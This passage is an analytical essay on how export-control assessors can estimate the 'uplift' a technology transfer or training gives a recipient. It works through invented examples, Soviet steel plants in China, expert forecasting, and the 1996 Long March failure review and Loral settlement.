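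Kemp concludes that governments can no longer control centrifuge technology, so they should concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons. This is plausible as policy advice, but it doesn't settle whether to grant an individual request for training, since a recipient that could learn alone may still learn sooner with a teacher. Dennis values even a temporary delay, because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. Enriched uranium is also only one of the things a weapons programme needs.

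### Rating the inputs

The assessor can follow a short procedure that starts with defining a precise end use. "Missile capability" is too broad to rate, but "fifty usable copies of this missile part in a year" is specific enough for the assessor to work out what the recipient would need.

The assessor then lists the four inputs in Stewart's model and rates each one as held, obtainable or missing. An input is held if the recipient has used it successfully, so a machine still in its crate does not count. It is obtainable if the assessor can name another source, or if the recipient could plausibly develop it alone soon enough to matter. Otherwise it is missing. Kemp's and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings are a good reason to add a line for organisation. Montgomery calls this absorption capacity, which includes money, the ability to focus and experiment, and organisational maturity.

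For the machine-tool customer, assume that the authority suspects a missile use and has gathered the following evidence.

| Input | What the assessor knows | Rating | Does the package supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The customer has an older machine, and rival makers sell suitable new ones | Obtainable | Yes, through the machine |
| Materials | The customer already buys and works the same alloy for turbines | Held | No |
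| Explicit knowledge | The customer has drawings, and textbooks cover the general method | Held | A little, through the operator course |
| Tacit knowledge | Parts drift out of tolerance as the machine warms up, and nobody on the staff can correct it | Missing | Yes, through the placement and perhaps the troubleshooting line |
| Organisation | The customer tests its parts and changes its methods when they fail | Held | No |

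The placement supplies what the customer lacks, although the machine is probably the most expensive part of the sale. The visiting engineer will spend her year on the problem the customer has been unable to solve, working beside people who know how to solve it. The operator course matters much less, because the customer is not failing at routine operation.

To check the answer, the assessor can ask whether the recipient could make the part if it got the missing input tomorrow. If not, something else is missing too. Suppose the customer also had no source of the alloy. The placement would not produce a missile part until the customer found one, but the engineer would keep her skill. The assessor should therefore record the placement as a contribution that could become important later, and look at it again if the customer finds a supplier.

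Training supplies the missing input only if the teacher has it, the course includes it and the learner will use it in the programme. Dennis reads a 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency as indicating that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach how to make specialised electronics for detonators. If so, the teacher's experience closely matched a narrow gap. Dennis adds that Iran may have been able to develop the same items alone, so an assessor might have rated the skill as obtainable rather than missing. The teaching would still have been serious assistance, but its value would have been the time it saved.

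The evidence for these ratings is often indirect. Purchases show what equipment a recipient has, but little about its skill. Rejected parts, failed tests, staff backgrounds and the recipient's own questions are better evidence. If a recipient keeps calling a supplier about the same problem, that problem probably indicates what it lacks.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

The assessor should start again if the recipient makes progress that the diagnosis can't explain. For example, if the machine-tool customer begins to produce accurate parts before its engineer leaves for the laboratory, it either already had the skill or found another teacher. If a recipient keeps buying the input it supposedly lacked but its output does not improve, as with equipment for carbon fibre, the bottleneck is somewhere else.

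The assessor may also have expected the wrong technical route. According to Dennis, intelligence agencies misjudged the skill of Iraq's nuclear engineers before the 1991 Gulf War. They assumed that Iraq would begin where other countries had left off, but it was using calutrons, an enrichment technology from the Manhattan Project. Purchases that look too old or too crude for the expected programme may belong to a different one.

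Another warning sign is that nobody can name the people who would use the assistance. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis finds it unclear who in Libya could have operated one. An assessor who counted only the equipment would have judged Libya far more capable than it was. If a programme slows or changes direction after help arrives, as Pakistan's did, the assessor should also ask whether the recipient could absorb the help.

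A recipient may also progress slowly because it isn't trying very hard, which no inventory of inputs will reveal. Montgomery thinks that a lack of clear motivation helped to keep the nuclear programmes of Japan, Switzerland, Sweden and several other countries at an early stage, though he concedes that motivation is difficult to study. A programme that is trying but lacks skill usually leaves failed tests and discarded parts, while one that has hardly tried leaves very little. If its government later decides to try harder, the second kind of programme may need much less help than its record suggests.

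## Estimating how much difference the assistance makes

Once the assessor knows what the recipient lacks, uplift becomes the difference between two chances.

*Uplift = chance of reaching the capability by a set date with the transfer − chance of reaching it by the same date without the transfer*

The difference the assistance makes is the recipient's chance of success with it minus the chance without it, which is the counterfactual. Both chances refer to the same end use, such as producing fifty usable missile parts in a year. The difference can be negative. If Khan's centrifuge plans slowed Pakistan down, for example, they lowered its chance of success for some years.

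Estimates of uplift depend heavily on the baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's framework, which tests for "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools but doesn't define "material". That baseline suits an amateur working alone, but it would overstate the uplift for a company that could hire a retired engineer, because it leaves out the help the engineer could provide.

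Estimating only the recipient's chance of success also misses some kinds of help. Even a recipient that was certain to succeed anyway can benefit. A course might save two years, raise the share of parts that pass inspection, let a workshop make five hundred parts instead of fifty, or turn one capable workshop into six. The assessor should therefore record time, quality, scale and the number of capable actors separately.

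*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly separates a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to reach bigger and better-defended victims. An attacker who still fails nineteen times in twenty but can try ten times as often can expect ten times as many successes, and a test of single attempts would miss that gain.

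### An invented example

Suppose the machine-tool customer secretly wants to make the missile parts. The table gives invented figures for the customer's chance of success within five years. "Equipment" means the new machine and "training" means the year's placement.

| | Without training | With training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without equipment | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| With equipment | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
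| Gain from equipment | 0.05 | 0.25 | |

The training adds 0.10 if the customer has to keep using its old machine, and 0.30 if it has the new one.

Suppose that one officer handles the machine, another handles the placement, and each assumes that the other request will be refused. They estimate gains of 0.05 and 0.10 and might expect 0.15 in total. If both approve, the customer's chance rises from 0.10 to 0.45, a gain of 0.35. If each officer instead assumes that the other has already approved, they estimate 0.25 and 0.30, which total 0.55 and overstate the gain. Of the 0.35 gain, 0.20 appears only when the customer has both inputs, so the first total omits it and the second counts it twice.

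The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each component's contribution over the possible orders. Training adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.20. Equipment adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The two shares add up to the full 0.35.

These shares help divide responsibility between suppliers, but they are usually the wrong figures for a licensing decision. If the machine has already left the factory, refusing the placement would prevent 0.30, while refusing the whole package would prevent 0.35. The Shapley figure of 0.20 would be right if the officer thought the customer had an even chance of getting the machine.

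### Soviet steel plants in China

Suppliers usually send machines and instructors together, so real cases that separate their effects are hard to find. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) studies one in China. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build copies of its own factories there, equip them with its best machinery and send experts to train the staff. The deliveries ran late, and in July 1960, after the two governments had fallen out, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped the shipments. Of 304 steel plants, 98 had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery and 115 had received neither.

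Accidents seem to have played a large part in which plants got Soviet equipment and training. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were supposed to get the same model of Soviet blast furnace, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The instructors left the Soviet Union late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and reached only Baotou before the Soviet withdrawal. A visitor in the early 1960s found Baotou producing high-quality steel, while workers at Tangshan copied Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapped much of their output.

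For the first two years, plants with only the machinery showed no clear advantage over plants with neither machinery nor training. By the seventh year they were making 12 per cent more steel, but after 20 years the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also had the training outproduced the machinery-only plants by 7.9 per cent after two years, 19.1 per cent after 20 and 48.7 per cent after 40.

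An Italian programme from the same decade had similar results. *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run* (Microeconomic Insights) explains that the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American firms and subsidised loans for American machines, but budget cuts left some applicants without either. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, found that the gains from the visits lasted at least fifteen years, while those from the machines levelled off, and that the two worked better together.

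These studies support the general pattern of the invented example, though not its numbers. No Chinese plant received training alone, so one cell of the table would be empty and the steel data can't be used to calculate a Shapley value. The Soviet course was also far longer than most, as it was meant to last about three years and covered planning and quality control as well as the machines. Finally, the outcome was tonnes of steel in a planned economy, whereas a government that wants a few working weapons may not care whether its factory is still ahead in 40 years.

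### Allowing for diversion and another trainer

The gain of 0.30 assumes that the customer will use the training for missiles and that nobody else would provide it. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of diversion and a 0.6 chance that an equally good trainer would step in if this one refused. The chance that no one would step in is 0.4, so the expected uplift is

0.30 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024

or about one chance in forty. If the customer can't get the equipment, the same calculation gives 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008, a third as much. A decision about the machine can therefore change the right decision about the placement.

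The calculation is valid only if the customer's 0.15 chance without training excludes help from other trainers. If that figure already includes them, multiplying by 0.4 counts them twice. The calculation also treats diversion and substitution as unrelated, which may be wrong. A customer with a secret missile order might look harder for a second trainer than an honest customer would, or careful trainers might turn it away.

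### How much of the gain is time

Suppose that over fifteen years a customer with the equipment has a 0.80 chance of success without training and 0.85 with it. If the other two figures stay the same, the uplift is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.004, one sixth of the five-year figure. The uplift is smaller because a customer that has fifteen years will probably succeed without the training, although it will take longer.

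The assessor can estimate how much sooner the customer would have the capability by adding up the gap between the two chances over the whole period. Suppose the gap grows steadily to 0.30 over the first five years, then shrinks steadily to 0.05 by the fifteenth. It adds up to 2.5 years, the average time saved within that period. After allowing for diversion and substitution, the average is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. That average combines many cases in which the training changes nothing with a few in which it saves the customer several years.

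The gain from assistance sometimes grows over a longer horizon. Among the steel plants, the advantage from training kept growing for 40 years, because output isn't capped at 1 the way a chance of success is. An assessor who cares about scale or quality could therefore underestimate the effect of training by looking only five years ahead.

### "Someone else would supply it"

Suppliers can defend a doubtful sale by saying that a competitor would make it anyway. This argument is relevant, and the 0.6 in the example represents it, but the supplier has an interest in exaggerating it. The assessor should ask for the name of the other trainer, then check that this trainer has the particular skill, may legally teach it, would accept this customer and could start soon. If nobody can name another trainer, the assessor should set the chance of substitution low.

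The estimate also depends on how good the substitute is. Suppose the rival would raise the customer's chance to only 0.30 instead of 0.45. Without the first trainer, the customer's chance would be 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.24. The first trainer then adds 0.21, or 0.042 after allowing for diversion, which is nearly twice the original estimate of 0.024.

The Chinese steel plants had few real substitutes for the Soviet experts. Many people in the world understood steelmaking, but very few could have taught the workers at Tangshan. Some Japanese engineers had stayed in Manchuria and were training Chinese staff, but officials barred them from the new Soviet machines for fear of spying, and most had gone home by 1953. The Soviet experts couldn't easily fill in for one another, because each had learned to operate specific machinery and the translators had learned the vocabulary of one project.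 After 1960, a Western embargo closed off most other sources until at least 1978.

The obvious objection to the argument is that every supplier can use it. Suppose two trainers are equally good, and each would certainly step in if the other refused. Each can correctly estimate its own uplift as zero, yet the customer that has the equipment still goes from 0.15 to 0.45 because one of them accepts. The Shapley value would split this gain of 0.30 equally, assigning 0.15 to each. A trainer that refused alone would still not prevent the gain, since the other would accept, but the two are jointly responsible for a gain that neither counts in its own estimate.

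The right figure therefore depends on who is deciding. In the main example, a company that refuses on its own prevents 0.024. A government that could persuade every capable trainer to refuse would prevent 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, two and a half times as much. This is a good reason for supplier states to coordinate their controls. A single refusal can also influence other trainers, and if it lowered the chance of substitution from 0.6 to 0.4, it would prevent 0.036.

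### What the calculation omits

So far the calculation has covered one customer and one programme, but people who have learned a skill can teach it to others. Giorcelli and Li also studied the plants that supplied the 304 steel plants or bought from them. These related plants were not eligible for Soviet help, but those linked to trained plants produced 20.3 per cent more than those linked to plants with only the machinery. A likely reason is that the trained plants ran courses for engineers and technicians from related plants as well as their own.

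Skills can also outlast the project they were learned for. The trained steel plants were more likely to adopt two later steelmaking technologies, one of which replaced the Soviet equipment. The machine-tool customer's engineer might use her methods on parts for a different weapon, which an estimate limited to this missile would miss. If the assessor can name another plausible programme, they should estimate the effect on it separately.

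Skill loss works in the opposite direction. If the customer has no plan to practise or teach the skill, the assessor can allow for this by lowering the later chances of success. The Chinese plants had such plans and opened training schools, which mattered most during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in the country stopped.

### Many small transfers

Small transfers can add up, as another invented example shows. A programme needs four skills, each taught in a separate course. Its chance of success is 0.05 with three or fewer skills and 0.45 with all four, so the first three courses each have an uplift of zero and the fourth has an uplift of 0.40. An officer who considers each course separately will approve the first three without concern, and the programme will then need only one more course to raise its chance of success to 0.45.

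The US Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Are Needed to Meet the Export Licensing Requirements* (1999) describes a cumulative effect as the impact of a proposed export when added to past exports to a country of concern. Licensing officers told the inspectors that they didn't routinely analyse this effect. They often remembered what a particular buyer had received, because they tended to handle similar applications, but that knowledge depended on the same officer staying in the job. The Energy Department's laboratories made a limited assessment of cumulative effects for nuclear dual-use exports.

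In *Export Licensing Processes for Dual-Use Commodities and Munitions*, Mancuso (1999), the Defense Department's acting inspector general, told senators that the government had no overall mechanism for this analysis. The Defense Department had not carried out the annual assessments that its rules required. The State Department Office of Inspector General also found that licensing did not fully measure the effect.

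The Commerce Department's licensing bureau agreed that tracking cumulative effects was desirable but called it difficult. It pointed out that these effects also come from goods that need no licence and from foreign suppliers, which its system would not record. It preferred to consider the effects when governments negotiate their shared control lists. The inspectors thought this could help, but still wanted the government to track exports to particular countries.

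A list review could not replace the bureau's records, although the bureau was right that they were incomplete. Officials who review a list decide on each item for all buyers at once, so they won't notice that one buyer already has three of the four skills it needs. A running record for each recipient would show at least the skills it acquired under license. With each new request, the assessor should recalculate the recipient's chances and consider what the recipient is likely to acquire next.

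### Asking experts

Past cases are usually too few and too different to supply these probabilities, so someone has to estimate them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for AI misuse that would also work for assessing a training course. The assessor first estimates the risk without the help, then asks experts how particular evidence should change each factor. Each expert gives a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws many random values from those ranges and calculates the result each time, so the final answer reflects the experts' uncertainty.

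The model in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also uses historical cases and reference classes, groups of similar events whose frequency gives a starting estimate. For the machine-tool customer, a reference class might be companies that sent an engineer on a comparable placement. The assessor would ask how many of them were making difficult parts within five years, then adjust the estimate from there.

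Experts can be badly wrong about uplift. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete all three with only the internet and 27 per cent with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

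Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the actual success rates. Their median forecasts were 30 per cent without assistance and 40 per cent with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected about 8 and 16 per cent. The uplift implied by these medians was similar for both groups, at about 10 percentage points for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters, because the virologists had mostly overestimated what novices could do with or without assistance. This was one trial with small groups of forecasters, so it doesn't justify leaving specialists out. It is a good reason to ask forecasters for the chance of success with and without assistance, and not only for the uplift, so that the assessor can see where an estimate goes wrong.

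AI models could make such panels cheaper. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave language models the roles of different experts and had them share reasons and revise their estimates. In cybersecurity, the panels' answers had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with known benchmark results. But a panel that doubled every true probability would still correlate perfectly, even though its estimates of uplift would be twice the true values. Harder quantities, such as the chance of diversion, also have no known answers to check the estimates against.

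### Reporting a range

Experts' estimates can differ widely. When Parry and colleagues asked about the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, the median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range that the median alone would not show. The ranges became much narrower after the forecasters had seen the trial results and each other's predictions. This may be partly because they had better information and partly because they moved towards the group's view.

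For the placement, suppose the experts put the gain from training between 0.20 and 0.45, the chance of diversion between 0.1 and 0.4, and the chance that nobody else would step in between 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.004, and multiplying the three highest gives 0.144, but the three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the assessor treats each range as a 90 per cent interval on a logarithmic scale, and the factors as independent, the combined interval is roughly 0.008 to 0.07. If the factors tend to rise together, the combined interval is wider.

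The assessor should also give the change in both absolute and relative terms. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several hypothetical capabilities. That is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. A reader who saw only one of these figures might misjudge the size of the change.

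The entry for the placement might then read: "If the customer receives the machine, the placement raises the customer's chance of making fifty usable missile parts a year within five years by about 0.024, with a likely range of 0.008 to 0.07. This assumes a 0.2 chance of diversion and a 0.6 chance that another trainer would step in. Over fifteen years, most of the gain is time saved. The estimate excludes onward teaching."

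## A worked case: the 1996 Long March launch failure review

The machine-tool example uses invented figures, but in a real case the assessor has to work from records that the parties dispute. In 1996 a group of Western engineers commented on China's investigation of a failed rocket. American officials spent the next two years trying to establish how much China had gained, and produced five assessments that disagree with each other.

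### The crash and the review

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket took off from Xichang in south-western China carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite from the American company Loral. The rocket tipped over before it cleared the tower and hit a hillside after 22 seconds. The explosion destroyed a nearby village. China reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100.

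China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launch, announced on 27 February that the rocket's guidance unit had failed. Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures. They demanded a final report on the cause and an independent review of China's investigation before they would cover the next American-built satellite.

China Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, to chair the review. He recruited colleagues from Loral, two engineers from the rival satellite maker Hughes, one from Daimler-Benz Aerospace in Germany and several retired specialists. They met Chinese engineers in California in late April and again a week later in Beijing, where they also toured the guidance workshops and commented on quality control.

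Loral had State Department licences for the launch, but none covered a failure investigation. Its licences for two other launches, issued in January and February 1996, expressly excluded failure investigations. On 11 April an outside member of Loral's security committee advised the company to show any report to the State Department before China saw it, but nobody passed this advice on to Lim. At the first meeting, Loral's technology control manager told the reviewers that they had no licence but could ask questions and discuss public information. He was wrong about public information, which can still form part of a defense service.

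Loral faxed a draft report to China Great Wall on 7 May and the final version, without its attachments, on 10 May. The complete document was about 200 pages, including minutes and lists of questions and answers. A Defense Department analyst learned of it a few days later from a trade newspaper, and the State Department told the companies to stop.

### The fault in the guidance unit

The guidance unit holds a small platform steady inside nested frames, which electric motors turn as the rocket moves. The unit measures the rocket's tilt against this platform. The Chinese investigators suspected a wire to the inner frame's motor. They thought the rocket would veer several times, as witnesses had seen it do, if the wire kept losing contact and reconnecting.

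The reviewers found this theory implausible. China's tests had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and the theory didn't explain why a sensor on another part, the follow-up frame, had sent back a flat signal instead of an oscillating one. The Chinese engineers had dismissed the signal as bad data. The reviewers asked them to explain it, suggested that the break might be elsewhere in the unit, and recommended a simulation of the whole flight followed by a test with real hardware.

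According to documents that China Great Wall later showed to Loral, tests on the follow-up frame began about 20 May, ten days after the final fax. The tests ruled out the inner frame as the cause. China Great Wall eventually traced the crash to deteriorated joints between gold and aluminium inside a power module for the follow-up frame. The reviewers had named the follow-up frame as a possible cause but had not found the faulty joints.

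### Five official assessments

The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which appears in the table, was the Defense Department's office for export controls.

| Assessment | What officials examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, June 1996 | The preliminary report, for its value to China's ballistic missiles | It disclosed no significant missile know-how |
| Defense Department, August 1996 | The minutes and both versions of the report | The review very likely led China to the true fault; potential for moderate harm to national security |
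| State Department, March 1997 | The review's documents and other agencies' views | The information could significantly improve the making and reliability of this guidance unit |
| DTSA, May 1997 | The whole exchange and whether it needed a licence | The companies performed an unlicensed defense service that was likely to make rockets and missiles more reliable |
| Interagency team, July 1998 (draft) | Questions left over from the earlier assessments | China may have found the fault sooner; exposure to Western diagnostic methods was the greatest concern |

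The CIA and the State Department disagreed partly because they addressed different questions, and both could be right. The CIA considered only missile proliferation, and gave its view before China had announced the cause of the crash. The State Department's finding was about the guidance unit of one rocket.

The Defense Department and the interagency team, however, made different assumptions about what China would have done without the reviewers' advice. The Defense Department thought China would probably not have run the decisive tests. The interagency team claimed only that the advice may have saved time. Even a small time saving could have mattered, because the Long March 3A, 3B and 3C all used the same guidance system and finding the fault earlier might have prevented another crash.

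The interagency team worried most about diagnostic methods because engineers who learn them can use them on any rocket or missile, whereas replacing a bad power module repairs only one type of guidance unit. The Chinese engineers had watched experienced people list rival causes of the Chinese rocket's failure, account for every awkward reading and test each explanation against the whole flight. Watching others work on a problem of one's own is a good way to acquire tacit knowledge. Chang Yang, the deputy head of a Beijing institute that worked on guidance, attended both sets of meetings. China's rocket and missile designers had close links, so he could have passed on what he learned.

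Still, the team was concerned about exposure, which is weaker evidence of uplift than a change in how Chinese engineers investigated later failures. The meetings were also short, and some reviewers thought the interpreters in Beijing lacked technical training.

### Who found the fault?

*China* (Kan, 2003), a report for the US Congress, sets out Loral's defence. Loral said that China alone had investigated the crash and found a defective solder joint, which the company called a "low-tech" matter. According to Loral, the review committee was formed because the insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the result. The committee ran no tests, supplied no test data and, as far as Loral's engineers could determine, conveyed no significant technology. Loral admitted that it had sent the committee's report before consulting the State Department, but said that it told the government as soon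 as its executives found out.

Loral's president said he had approved Lim's role because of serious safety problems at the launch site. Hughes concluded that its two engineers had exported nothing without authorisation. They had reportedly advised Loral to get approval before giving China any documents.

A consultant can help a great deal by telling an investigator which test to run, which weakens Loral's point about tests. Loral also maintained that its participation led to none of the improvements China announced. In April 1997 China presented 44 corrective actions, which addressed all of the reviewers' recommendations. Only two of the 44 had clearly appeared on China's list from a year earlier, before the review committee met. That suggests the reviewers had some influence, but China had found the true cause of the failure in the meantime and would have lengthened the list anyway.

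China denied that it had needed any help. Its rebuttal of July 1999, *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*, dates the decision to simulate a failure of the follow-up frame to 9 April, before the committee's first meeting. By its account, engineers began writing the test plan on 16 April and spent a month preparing models, software and equipment, which is why the decisive test took place in mid-May. The rebuttal also argues that the committee could not have located a bad joint, because it worked for only four days and with limited material, as China did not want to reveal its manufacturing secrets in a competitive market. It adds that the bad joint was a matter of component quality, so there was no guidance design to improve.

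If this timetable is right, the reviewers saved China very little time in finding the fault. The month of preparation is plausible, since engineers could hardly have built such a test in the ten days after the final fax. However, the reviewers had been raising doubts in person since late April, and at the Beijing meeting China Great Wall showed them a diagram of possible causes with everything except the inner frame ruled out. According to the rebuttal, China shared only results it had proved by testing, but that doesn't explain why the company would rule out a cause its own engineers were preparing to test. The rebuttal names the test plan but does not reproduce it, so the early date depends on China's own account.

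In *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) examined the findings of a US House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox. The committee had concluded that the satellite companies' know-how had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would help future missiles. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert on Soviet and Chinese missiles, wrote the chapter on these claims.

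Franklin objects that the committee assumed the worst throughout, crediting the reviewers with the whole discovery and presuming that China would otherwise never have found the fault. China had suspected the follow-up frame early on, and Franklin thinks some junior engineers, who did not attend the meetings, would have been unhappy with a theory that contradicted the flight data. The reviewers' report was one of many things the Chinese team had to consider. He sees the review as straightforward engineering analysis of the kind those junior engineers were probably already doing. Most of the later corrections were stricter design reviews, environmental tests and quality control, which he would expect from any organisation after a string of failures. He adds that the United States had an interest in reliable Chinese rockets because they mostly launched American-built satellites.

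Franklin's guess about the junior engineers is reasonable, but he offers no testimony from them. He also accepts the interagency team's view that the review may have sped up the discovery, and he thinks the Americans taught the Chinese one important lesson by refusing to accept an explanation that left even a slight discrepancy in the data. This is close to what the interagency team meant by diagnostic methods, so he and the team disagree more about the value of what China saw than about what it saw.

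An assessor could therefore give a range for how much the reviewers helped China diagnose the fault. At the low end, China was about to run the same test anyway and gained perhaps a few days. At the high end, China would have kept the inner-frame explanation without their help and lost another rocket. One reviewer believed that China would have stuck to its theory. Dated laboratory records from April 1996 would narrow this range more than another expert opinion.

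### Twenty-eight launches in a row

According to Kan, China reported 28 consecutive successful launches after the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996. The streak began on 20 October 1996 and was still unbroken when she updated her report in October 2003. Some saw the streak as a sign that American technology had helped.

If every launch has the same reliability, *r*, and the results are independent, the chance of 28 successes in a row is *r* to the power of 28. That chance is about 5 per cent at 90 per cent reliability and about 24 per cent at 95 per cent, so the run is between four and five times as likely at the higher reliability.

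China's rebuttal lists 6 failures in 57 Long March launches from 1970 to May 1999, a success rate of 89.5 per cent. That total includes the first part of a run of 28 straight successes, so the success rate before the run was lower. At a success rate of 85 per cent, the chance of such a run is only about 1 per cent, so the run is fairly good evidence that the rockets had improved.

The evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, the starting date depended on the results, because counting from the last failure to the present always gives an unbroken run of successes. Second, the count mixes different rockets. At least six launches in the run used the Long March 2C, which, according to the rebuttal, had succeeded in all 20 of its launches up to the end of 1998. If the other 22 launches in the run each had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them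 would succeed is about 10 per cent.

The run of launches also can't show who caused an improvement. China threw out the remaining power modules from the faulty batch, tightened its quality control and gained experience with the Long March 3B, which had crashed on its first commercial launch. The insurers gave it a strong financial reason to do all this. Comparing the rockets that shared the faulty guidance system with those that did not would be more informative than looking at the total. But even a large improvement in the first group might be due to the new modules rather than anything the reviewers taught.

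### From rockets to missiles

China developed its first Long March rockets from ballistic missiles. Kan notes that the DF-5A, an intercontinental missile, also serves as the booster for the Long March 2, 3 and 4 series. She reproduces a CIA comparison of eleven kinds of technology, in which six, including engines and propellants, are the same in rockets and missiles. Only the warhead is unique to missiles. The other four, including inertial guidance, are similar, and the CIA said they need case-by-case comparison.

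The Cox committee and the interagency team also disagreed about this guidance unit. The committee thought that China could adapt it for the DF-31, a new road-mobile missile, because the unit was light and compact. China would first have to make it more rugged, and would probably prefer a better one if it had one. The interagency team considered the unit an unlikely choice for future intercontinental missiles. Franklin calls the committee's judgement overly speculative, because a road-mobile missile has to withstand rough handling and faster acceleration than a satellite launcher.

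The other differences between rockets and missiles affect some kinds of advice more than others. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists argued that Long March rockets are longer than the DF-5A and have larger nose cones, so they face different stresses. Advice on protecting a satellite from those stresses may be of little use to a missile designer. But missiles need sound joints and careful testing as much as rockets do, so the reviewers' comments on quality control could transfer more easily than a correction to the guidance unit.

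Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in October 1998 that any transfers connected with satellite launches had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally", and that they had helped China solve a guidance problem in one missile sooner. Franklin puts China's intercontinental force at fewer than thirty missiles. As an illustration, if reliability rose from 90 to 95 per cent in a force of thirty, the expected number of working missiles would rise from 27 to 28.5. This assumes that the whole improvement carried over to missiles, which nobody has shown, and it leaves out any benefit to later designs.

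### Separating the breach from the uplift

Loral settled with the U.S. Department of State in January 2002. The consent agreement set a $20 million penalty, with $14 million going to the government and $6 million to improving compliance. Loral neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it accepted that a company can perform a defense service even when it relies only on public information. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigation without bringing charges.

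Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled for $32 million in March 2003. Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003) divides the $20 million in cash into $15 million from Hughes and $5 million from Boeing. The remaining $12 million covered past and future spending on compliance. The $32 million is not a penalty for the 1996 review alone, because the State Department's 123 charges, as SpaceNews reported, also concerned a 1995 launch failure and other satellite projects.

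None of these amounts measures uplift. The rule on defense services sets no minimum benefit, so Loral would have needed a licence even if China had already known everything in the report. The government sometimes conflated whether Loral needed a licence with whether China benefited. *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (U.S. Customs Service, 2002) described the penalty as one for allegedly passing technology to China "to improve its missile guidance systems", but the settlement did not establish that China's missiles had improved.

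Official approval is also a poor guide to uplift. Hughes analysed the January 1995 Long March 2E failure that destroyed the Apstar 2 satellite. A Commerce Department licensing officer cleared the company's report for release to China without consulting the State or Defense Departments. In December 1998 the Defense Department concluded that Hughes had given China enough know-how to correct its oversimplified mathematical models of the forces on a rocket. If so, this approved help may have been worth more to China than Loral's unlicensed advice.

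According to China's rebuttal, the modelling method had appeared in a Chinese journal in 1980 and later in a university textbook. Franklin writes that after an earlier Hughes satellite was lost in 1992, Chinese engineers added rivets to the fairing, the cover that protects the satellite, instead of strengthening the fairing's structure as Hughes had suggested. The next launch succeeded, but the Apstar 2 launch then failed in the same way. An assessor who counted only what Hughes had disclosed after the 1992 loss would have overestimated what China gained from it.

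Congress responded to the controversy by returning satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective 15 March 1999. The same law required a licence to take part in any launch failure investigation. The change of department addresses the problem in the 1995 case better than the one in the Loral case. Loral's launch licences had come from the State Department, which had already refused to allow failure analysis in the two licences of early 1996. Loral got into trouble because the people who knew about the restriction did not stop the people writing the report.

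The new rules also applied to much more than launch failures. Franklin warned that the number of licences could rise from a few dozen a year to thousands, and that university research satellites now came under the same controls as munitions. Stanford withdrew from one international project as a result. Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, concludes that the harm to American industry, and eventually to the armed forces that depend on it, outweighed the security benefits. He argues that three overlapping disputes made the law possible. Advocates of engagement with China opposed advocates of containment, the State and Commerce Departments competed for control of satellite licensing, and congressional Republicans were fighting the Clinton administration, which could not risk opposing the law during the impeachment proceedings.

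Supporters of the law replied that commercial interests should never outweigh national security, and that any help with Chinese rockets would also help Chinese missiles. The 1996 case gives them some support on diagnostic methods, but much less on the guidance unit. Even on their view, the separate licence for failure investigations would have covered both the Hughes and the Loral reviews without requiring the government to treat a university's scientific instruments as munitions.

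## What the record of civil nuclear assistance shows

Finding out how often civil help ends in a weapon requires following many recipients for decades, which a single launch review can't do. Nuclear energy is probably the only field with such a record. Since the 1950s governments have sold reactors abroad, taught foreign scientists and paid for fellowships, all for peaceful purposes, and historians know fairly well which recipients later tried to build a bomb. For *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000.

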